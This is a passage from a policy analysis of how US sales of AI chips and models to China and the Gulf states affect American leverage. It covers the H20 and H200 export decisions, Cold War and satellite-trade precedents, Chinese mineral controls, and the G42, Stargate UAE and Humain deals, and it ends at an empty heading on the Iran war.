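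When an American company sells a model to China, the supply effect helps China and the influence effect helps the United States. The influence is only as large as the harm that a cut-off would do. If a customer gains V a year from the American model and would gain A from the best substitute, and switching costs it S, then losing access for t years costs it

(V − A) × t + S

Suppose a Chinese retailer saves $10 million a year with an American model, would save $9 million with a Chinese one, and would spend $500,000 adapting its software to switch. Losing the American model would cost it $1.5 million in the first year. Beijing would not change its policy on Taiwan to avoid that loss. The threat of losing access would matter only if the American model were far better than the alternatives or very slow to replace.

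*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, makes a related distinction between a country's "sensitivity", the loss it suffers before it can adjust, and its "vulnerability", the loss that remains afterward. Lasting power over a country comes from its vulnerability. Chinese companies are sensitive to losing American models, since their engineers would immediately lose some of their best tools. But they are probably not very vulnerable, because Chinese models are only months behind and improving.

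Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains why some cut-offs work very well. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch its users or shut them out. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under European Union sanctions, and those banks had no comparable network to join. By contrast, a Chinese company that loses Claude or GPT can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 the same day. The June order against foreign users of Fable and Mythos showed that Washington can stop the supply, but it didn't test whether a threat brings concessions, because Washington asked the foreign users for nothing.

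The claim that buyers will build less of their own technology comes mainly from officials and companies who want to sell. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The claim holds if companies in the buying country choose what to buy, and if they and their government trust the supply to continue. Farrell and Newman expected states that feared a cut-off to try to reduce their exposure, even at some cost.

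The idea that trade prevents war is much older, and the First World War is the usual objection to it, since Britain and Germany traded heavily until 1914. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, offered an explanation in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Leaders care about the trade they expect in future more than about the trade they have now. If p is the chance that trade continues, B its benefit and C the cost of losing it, the expected value of the relationship is roughly

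pB − (1 − p)C

Suppose a country gains 10 from trade and loses 20 if it is cut off. If it is 90 per cent sure of its supplies, the expected value of trade is 7, and it has a good reason to keep the peace. At 50 per cent the expected value is −5, and the same dependence gives it a reason to seize the goods while it still can. Japan depended on American oil in 1941, lost access to it that summer, and attacked in December, partly to secure the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

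Access to American models probably adds little to either B or C, because China could use its own if it lost access. Chips matter more. An invasion of Taiwan would probably stop production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's advanced chips, so some analysts argue that China has more to lose from invading if it can buy those chips. The argument has some force, but Beijing treats Taiwan as a question of sovereignty, and lost chips would be a small part of its losses in a war.

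The claim about talks also draws on Keohane and Nye's theory of complex interdependence, a condition in which many kinds of contact connect two societies and officials can link progress on one subject to another. The theory supports model sales in particular only if officials would meet less, or agree less, without the sales.

### The H20 and H200

Chips are the closest test of these claims, because since spring 2025 Washington has stopped sales to China, restored them and attached conditions. The first case was the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to stay within US limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration reversed its decision, which Lutnick linked to a deal under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets.

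In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

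Late that year, after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States would also allow sales of the H200, which is much more powerful. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and that it will send China no more than half as many of the chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

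Oddly, the rule's easier review covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in mainland China or Macau. If ByteDance wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial, although an American inspector could visit Malaysia far more easily than Beijing.

Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a share of the revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing, and Washington charges a 25 per cent tariff when they do, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government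 earned about $600 million. That is a small sum for the US Treasury, so losing it would not stop Washington from cutting China off.

### Why the licensed chips did not move

By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. In July Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in mid-September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

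Beijing allowed some imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). At 700 watts each, they would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

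| Licensed H200s | Number of chips reported |
|---|---|
| US allowance for each approved buyer | Up to 75,000 (Stan) or 100,000 (James) |
| Total that Beijing was reportedly willing to admit | Fewer than 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 |
| Received by each of several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 |

The figure for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An eight-chip H200 server cost about two million yuan in China in late 2025, or roughly $36,000 per chip. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would pay for only about 130,000 chips. Either Nvidia had shipped many chips that it had not yet counted as sales, or Reuters' sources overestimated the stock. By any of these figures, the companies had received far fewer chips than Washington was willing to allow.

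Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for an H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, a description that fit the Chinese government's policy better than the companies' demand. Nvidia announced the same month that it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume, and Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason.

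### What chips show about dependence

Beijing's policy is a compromise between its need for American chips and its fear of depending on them. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Chinese chips are weakest as a substitute for American ones in training, so China was buying what it could not yet make well and keeping the rest of the market for its own chipmakers.

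China's case weakens the claim that a buyer will build less. Lutnick's version of the claim assumed that developers would choose the better chip and the domestic industry would lose its customers. Chinese developers did try to choose the better chip, but their government overruled them. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since well before the first American controls on AI chips in 2022, so those controls don't explain the whole effort, and there is no good reason to expect sales to end it.

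American sales can slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers, but only to the extent that Beijing allows, and it can change its mind. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Beijing lets the cards in, that money will not go to Chinese chipmakers.

The claim is even weaker for models than for chips, because China already has several strong model developers, while Bessent thinks its chips are probably many years behind. ByteDance, for instance, buys OpenAI's models and still builds its own.

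The chip trade offers less evidence about threats, because Washington hardly had the chance to make one. It could not frighten Beijing by withholding H200s that Chinese customs was turning away. The H20 ban of April 2025 came closest to an effective threat, since lifting it helped to restart China's magnet exports. But China had restricted those exports in response to American tariffs, so Washington gave up one embargo to end another and was left roughly where it had started.

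Hirschman expected trade to create business interests in the dependent country that would lobby for good relations. China has such companies, but they failed to persuade Beijing to admit the chips. Lobbying was more successful in the United States, where Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, spent months pressing for H200 sales before Washington eased its policy. A seller that relies on Chinese customers will resist any plan to cut them off, which makes a threat to do so less believable.

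### American computers in the Soviet Union

During the Cold War, American companies could sell some computers to the Soviet Union if Washington and CoCom, the Western allies' committee on export controls, approved. The government generally refused the fastest machines and allowed slower ones for named civilian users. In the early 1970s the American company Control Data supplied a computer to the nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Licences could require a written promise of civilian use, visits by the seller's engineers and records of the machine's use. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell its much faster Cyber 76 to Soviet weather forecasters because weapons designers could also have used it.

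The Kama River truck plant exposed a weakness in this approach. American companies supplied the plant with equipment, including IBM computers, and it began making trucks in 1976. The Soviet army drove Kama trucks into Afghanistan in December 1979. The computers had stayed in the factory as promised, but the army benefited from what the factory made. An inspector checking how a Chinese shipbuilder uses an American model would face the same difficulty.

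The United States twice withheld computer equipment to put pressure on the Soviet Union. In July 1978, after Soviet courts convicted the dissidents Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg, President Carter blocked the sale of a Sperry Univac computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. A French supplier took over the order, and Shcharansky stayed in prison until 1986. In January 1980 the government cut off spare parts for the computers at Kama River, but Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan for nine more years. A few computers were never likely to matter more to Soviet leaders than the war. The TASS case also shows that a threat fails quickly when an ally will sell instead. Today the alternative supplier would be a Chinese company giving its model away.

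The Soviet Union became dependent on American computing, though mostly without buying it. In the late 1960s, its planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 machines instead of continuing with their own designs. Soviet computers then trailed IBM's until the Soviet Union dissolved, the kind of outcome supporters of sales hope for. But this dependence gave Washington no leverage, because it could not take back a design that Soviet engineers already had. Chinese developers who train on Claude's answers are in a similar position, although they do much more research of their own than the Soviet copyists did.

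### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let American-built satellites fly on Chinese Long March rockets, which were cheap at a time when launches were scarce. China accepted limits on the number and price of its launches, and agreed to let American guards watch the satellites until they left the ground. The first launch under the agreement was AsiaSat 1, in April 1990. Congress had barred such exports after the Tiananmen killings but allowed the president to waive the ban, and Presidents Bush and Clinton did so repeatedly.

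This trade gave Washington some influence. In August 1993 it stopped satellite exports to penalise China for selling M-11 missile parts to Pakistan. In October 1994 China promised not to export missiles of that class, and the United States lifted the sanctions. No computer sale to the Soviet Union produced anything comparable. Beijing wanted the launch business, had few other Western customers, and could meet the demand without giving up anything vital. But in 2000 the United States concluded that Chinese entities had continued to help Pakistan's missile programme, and it accepted a new promise from Beijing.

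The safeguards failed during an accident review that nobody was monitoring. In February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed just after take-off. Insurers wanted an explanation before covering another launch. Loral led the review, and the findings reached the Chinese engineers without a US licence. Hughes, another satellite maker, had given similar help after earlier failures. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox concluded that the two companies' advice had improved the reliability of Chinese rockets and could help China's missiles. Loral later paid $14 million to settle civil charges, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million.

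The guards had protected the satellites, but the leak came through engineers who wanted their customer to succeed. A model developer that keeps its weights on its own servers but sends staff to help a large Chinese customer would create the same kind of relationship. Its staff would know a lot about how the model works and have strong commercial reasons to help.

Congress responded by moving commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list in March 1999, which effectively ended American launches on Chinese rockets. Washington had carried out its threat and had nothing left to withdraw. A French-led manufacturer began to sell satellites free of controlled American parts, and one flew on a Long March rocket in 2005. American makers lost market share, though the market was also shrinking. China's rocket industry carried on without American customers, and by 2018 the country was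 launching more rockets than any other. The satellite trade may have helped that industry early on, but it clearly did not persuade Beijing to do without its own rockets.

### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

The leaders of the United States and China met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May they discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, and the US trade representative said afterwards that they had not discussed chip controls, according to Stan.

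The best evidence for the claim about talks comes from the preparations for the September meeting, when officials who had met because of tariffs also discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides exchanged views on AI during consultations on economic and trade issues. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent, who led on trade as Treasury Secretary, used that weekend to negotiate a channel for AI emergencies.

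At the end of the summit the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz noted that neither had explained which incidents would count. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News and the Associated Press, 2026) found no major breakthrough, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

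Model access was not part of the announced bargain. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists results ranging from a $30 billion arrangement on tariff cuts to the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo, but mentions neither chips nor models. Negotiators may have discussed either in private, though neither government had an obvious reason to bargain over models, because the largest American developers don't serve mainland China and Beijing blocks ChatGPT. Chips have been part of the wider trade bargaining, since both the H20 and the H200 decisions followed talks with China.

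On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials can share test methods without anyone selling a model. Trump had been unenthusiastic about going further, saying in September that new guardrails might cause the United States to lose its lead.

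The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington announced its rule on renting chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. On the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

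Bessent gave the main result after returning home, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, another Reuters report). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, so the agreement rests on Bessent's description, and it has no means of verification.

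These talks support a limited version of the claim. Regular trade negotiations gave officials a place to raise AI, and the warmer mood since the trade truce of late 2025 probably helped. It is harder to attribute the talks to the sale of any AI product. The two governments set up their incident channel while Chinese customs was blocking most licensed chips, and reached the military understanding in the week that Washington restricted rented chips. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, came seven months after BIS tightened its chip controls.

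Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. That same year, Congress was trying to punish the Japanese company Toshiba because its subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Governments that fear the same disaster can negotiate about it with very little high-technology trade between them. Model sales might still help in a smaller way by giving engineers on both sides a shared system to discuss, but no one has shown that such sales made a difference in 2026.

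### China's leverage through minerals

China can also threaten to stop selling. It produces nearly all the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar and fast chargers, and refines most of the world's rare earths. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington widened its chip controls. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences for rare-earth exports, and within weeks Ford had to stop production at a Chicago car factory for lack of magnets.

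American dependence on Chinese minerals and magnets is much closer to Hirschman's Bulgaria than anything in the model trade. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on Chinese gallium and germanium could cut American output by $3.4 billion. That is a tiny share of the economy, and Chinese customers could one day spend a similar sum on American models. But minerals and magnets are harder to replace, since a car factory cannot build cars without magnets, while a company that loses its American model can use a slightly worse one.

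In November 2025, as part of the trade truce, China suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year. On 24 November 2026, a week after threatening countermeasures over the American rule on rented chips, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) read the new date as roughly matching the truce, which runs until 10 January. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) said the extension showed goodwill. Both readings are reasonable, but extending for two months rather than twelve also means Beijing will decide again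 soon after a new US Congress takes office.

The suspension has never covered the American military, and Beijing still bans sales of dual-use items to US military users. OpenAI and Google try to draw the same line between civilian and military customers among Chinese buyers. Restrictions on both sides are equally hard to police. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply after the 2024 ban, and Chinese users get access to Claude through resellers.

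Beijing's threat has also begun to weaken, for the reason Farrell and Newman gave. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep much of its leverage for now. But the United States reacted to a cut-off as China had reacted to the chip controls, by paying more for a supply that no foreign government could stop.

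The minerals limit how hard Washington can press China on technology. Washington may have made some of its concessions on chips more to secure magnets than because of any theory about dependence, as Lutnick's explanation of the H20 decision suggests. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing was anxious to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to do it. Each government can hurt the other, but neither has so far used its most damaging measures.

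Beijing has restricted mineral exports in response to the US government's tariffs and chip controls. It did not do so when OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024 or when Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned groups in 2025. A federal ban on selling models to Chinese companies might provoke such restrictions, since China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures in September over accusations of distillation alone. Washington would have to weigh the risk of a magnet or gallium shortage before imposing a ban.

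## Sovereign AI deals in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are spending oil money on sovereign AI, meaning AI systems and data centres on a country's own territory or under its own control. American companies supply most of these systems and data centres. Both countries want hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, and neither has a company that makes them. A Chinese company that loses an American model can replace it within a day, so threatening to cut it off gives little leverage. The Gulf states would find it harder to replace what they buy.

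Both countries host US troops and can offer AI developers cheap energy and plenty of capital. But China buys much of their oil, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, supplies equipment for their mobile networks. The US government had tried to weaken those ties with China before the AI deals. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because it would not accept American demands about Huawei.

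### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

The main Emirati company in these deals is G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An American company that sells to G42 is therefore dealing with a senior member of the government.

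G42 once worked closely with Chinese companies. It used Huawei equipment, set up Covid-19 testing with the Chinese genetics company BGI, and held shares in ByteDance through an investment fund. In 2024 ThePrint described G42 as a focus of American fears that chips barred from direct export could reach China through the Middle East. Washington had required licences to export advanced chips to parts of the region since October 2023, so G42 could not grow without American approval.

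In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. In February 2024, G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. The German broadcaster DW cites a finding by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that the UAE severed all AI ties with China in 2023.

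The UAE still has ties to Chinese AI and investment, so "severed" is too strong. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. They could use Qwen without buying it, so there was no supplier to drop. Alibaba's cloud business also runs data centres in Dubai. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* notes that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund that backs G42, still invests in China, and puts its Chinese portfolio at over $200 billion. That figure is hard to believe, since Mubadala's assets worldwide were about $330 billion at the end of 2024, but the fund has clearly not left China.

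In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. Both companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Smith described some of the terms to Reuters the following month. G42 had to check who its customers were and could not use the technology for surveillance, and Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. If the partners later put model weights in the UAE, one option for protecting them was a "vault within a vault", a separate guarded area of the data centre for the chips and weights. The prospect of losing American chips probably did more to keep G42 to the terms than the threat of a fine, which would hardly worry a company with a royal owner and state backing.

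### The 2025 agreement and the chips

The United States and the UAE signed an agreement on AI when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to The Straits Times, the UAE got access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology. In return, it agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The UAE Embassy's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and US President* (2025) describes an earlier and much larger plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

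Reuters reported that the preliminary terms would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. This split is the agreement's main safeguard, because it leaves most of the chips with companies that Washington can punish directly.

As the table shows, the permissions came slowly at first and then quickly. The GB300, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has at least seven times the total processing performance of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020.

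| Date of approval | Who could receive the chips | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of another 60,400 A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies | No limit |

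The last row comes from the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July. The Edge Singapore confirms that the rule sets no cap on numbers. BIS also moved the UAE out of two country groups with tighter controls and into the group for close partners. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains that even after this move, a chip supplier needs a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on BIS's approved list.

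The list includes the Emirati armed forces but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. The American companies on it are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, so Anthropic would have to apply. Commerce must decide on a new applicant within 30 days, after consulting the State Department and the national security adviser. BIS considers how well the applicant follows the rules.

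G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. BIS expects both to become "U.S. companies" by then, and will make them apply again if they do not. The rule does not define the phrase. If G42 moved its headquarters to Delaware, American courts would have more power over it, but Sheikh Tahnoun could still control it.

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's controls on sensitive trade and its help in the American war against Iran. The trade controls are relevant to whether chips are safe in the UAE, but the help in the war is a reason to reward an ally and isn't evidence about the risk of diversion.

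The rule also does not cover model weights. BIS deleted its control on weights in November, so the main safeguard is now American developers' own caution.

### Stargate UAE

The planned UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi would use 5 gigawatts of power. That is about a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster with a first phase of 200 megawatts.

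In December 2025, G42 expected to finish that phase in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. A few months' delay is modest for a site in a war zone, but completed buildings do not show that 200 megawatts of chips are working. Only 4 per cent of the planned campus has reached this stage. G42's target for the full gigawatt was late 2028 (The National, 2025, *Stargate UAE progress*).

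The campus may not keep the Stargate name. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, and that the campus is said to have stopped using the name for its first phase.

Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing the site. OpenAI and Oracle will run the cluster, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, using Nvidia's GB300 systems and Cisco's networking. American staff will therefore control the software and decide who gets an account, while an Emirati company close to the country's authorities controls the land, the building and the power.

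Stargate UAE's partners describe its customers differently. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on Track for 2026 Launch* describes the site as dedicated to computing for American companies. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that it could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the best models. Both can be true if American companies rent the chips and sell services to Emirati customers. The UAE's own needs could not fill the site's capacity. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* quotes an analyst at the Middle East Institute as saying that one megawatt could support a mid-sized national-language model for a whole country, and the first phase alone has 200 megawatts. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks about the campus with more potential tenants, including Google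 and Microsoft.

If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the first phase can hold about 100,000 chips. The chips covered by the G42 licence of November 2025 would have filled about a third of that space. The site's capacity attracts American tenants but also makes customer checks hard, because a small share of it would be a large cluster for a Chinese developer.

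### What OpenAI sold to Abu Dhabi

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 for the signing of four agreements. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the deals with the government, Mubadala and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the deal with the state oil company.

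| Customer | What OpenAI's models will do | Where they run |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government | Check permit and certificate applications against official rules | Data centres in the UAE, through OpenAI's local service |
| ADNOC | Plan oil and gas fields, then analyse supply, demand and prices | G42's computers in the UAE |
| Mubadala | Find investments and assess their risks | Location not reported |
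| Inception42 | Reach government, businesses and schools under a five-year agreement | Location not reported |

The government's project turns policies and regulations into a form that an AI system can read. The first pilot, with the food safety authority, already handles food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision.

ADNOC expects a system that produces a development plan for an oil field in hours instead of months, but it has not yet installed the system, and the companies have given no date or price. The deal also includes cybersecurity work under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. Under the July rule, G42 can receive advanced chips without a licence, but ADNOC cannot because it is a state-owned corporation. ADNOC will instead buy a service that runs on G42's chips, much as a Chinese company in Singapore can buy a model's answers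 when it could not buy the servers.

A chip can only run a model whose weights are in its memory, so the weights of at least one OpenAI model are already hosted in the UAE, where the food-import pilot runs. OpenAI has not disclosed which model it is or how it protects the weights. The risk is small if the model is an older or smaller one. It would be larger if OpenAI offered its newest models on the same terms, because a host government that owns the building can eventually defeat today's hardware protections.

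The five-year agreement matters more for dependence than the pilot does. Once ministries have rewritten their rules for an OpenAI system and trained staff to use it, switching will take time and money. The Chinese retailer in the earlier example could change models for $500,000. A government whose permits, schools and oil company all use one supplier would pay far more, so a threat from Washington to cut off access would carry some weight. Abu Dhabi has probably noticed this, since the June order against Anthropic cut off every foreign user, including partners.

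### Humain

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The kingdom launched Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh, and the company signed chip deals with Nvidia and AMD and a cloud partnership with Amazon. That November it agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI.

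The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* gives Humain's target as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. The Information reported that Saudi officials plan data centres using 6.6 gigawatts nationwide by 2034. At 2 kilowatts each, the 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington authorised in November 2025 would use about 70 megawatts, a small part of these plans.

Alhurra describes that approval as conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE's July rule, so Washington can still review Saudi purchases one licence at a time.

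Saudi Arabia's ties to Chinese AI are in some ways more direct than the UAE's. In 2024 the venture arm of Aramco, the state oil company, invested in Zhipu, now Z.ai, a Chinese developer that BIS put on the Entity List the following January. In 2025 Aramco said it was running a DeepSeek model in one of its data centres. Neither broke American rules, since a Saudi company may invest in China and anyone may download DeepSeek's weights. But the US government is licensing chips to a country whose largest company helped fund one of OpenAI's Chinese competitors.

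### Would Huawei take the market?

The main argument for these deals is that the Gulf will build data centres anyway, and that if the United States refuses to sell, Chinese suppliers will get the business. The Trump administration made this reasoning general policy in July 2025 with an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers, and the packages the government selects can get federal loans and diplomatic help. The Emirati agreement came two months before the order but follows the same idea of selling the whole system at once to leave no room for Chinese components.

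Mike Sexton of Third Way, a Washington think tank, told Alhurra that such deals give Gulf governments an incentive to work less with Chinese companies. G42's history supports this. The company removed Huawei's equipment to get American chips, whereas an offer of fighter jets had not persuaded the United Arab Emirates to remove Huawei's equipment from its phone networks.

The argument is weaker for chips than for models as a forecast of what refusal would do. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of which would go to customers in China. Bloomberg reported the following month that Huawei had offered Gulf buyers only a few thousand older chips. Huawei has expanded since then, but Chinese developers are still short of advanced chips and would compete with Abu Dhabi for them. A refusal in 2025 would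 therefore have delayed the Emirati campus by years, and Huawei could not have built a similar one.

OpenAI's deal with Abu Dhabi probably displaces a Chinese product, but it adds less to American leverage than the chips that run its models. A Gulf ministry can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 today and run it on the Nvidia chips it already has, although Alhurra notes that Chinese open models may behave differently from American ones on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. If OpenAI had refused to serve Abu Dhabi's government, the food safety authority could have checked its permits with a Chinese model and lost little, because the task does not need the best model available.

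### Diversion, theft and surveillance

Critics of the deals worry first about diversion to China. Someone could smuggle the chips out, rent them to a Chinese company over the internet, or let Chinese engineers work on the systems. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and an inspector can check for smuggling by counting servers, but a count would not reveal the other two. About 334 Blackwell chips, roughly a third of one per cent of what Stargate UAE's first phase could hold, are enough to cross the limit in the November rule on rented computing power. A dishonest operator could hide a Chinese customer of that size among ordinary tenants more easily in Abu Dhabi than in a small data centre in Johor.

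The American operators reduce this risk because OpenAI and Oracle would have to fail to detect the customer or collude with it, and both have a great deal to lose. The protection is weaker for the chips that G42 buys and runs itself, where Washington relies mostly on the company's records.

The second worry is that the host government will steal the model's weights. The UAE has good reason not to try. OpenAI would leave, the US would stop chip exports, and the UAE would be left with one model that would lose most of its value within a year. A leak to China through an employee seems more likely than an official seizure, because it would need only one person and the government could deny involvement.

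Surveillance by Gulf governments of their own people gets less attention in Washington than diversion. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed the Emirati government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. The Associated Press found that G42 had been the app's registered shareholder. ToTok's founders denied the spying. Sexton told Alhurra that more work was needed to ensure American partnerships do not strengthen authoritarian governments.

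The permit system reads documents and applies rules to them, and it can do the same with messages, though the project does not look like a tool of repression. A government that insists on local processing usually wants the seller to see less. In 2024, Microsoft's contract with G42 prohibited surveillance use. Whether the OpenAI agreements contain a similar clause is not public. Refusing the sale would not prevent surveillance, because Abu Dhabi could use a Chinese open model to read messages, but a contract can keep American staff and machines out of it.

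### The Iran war

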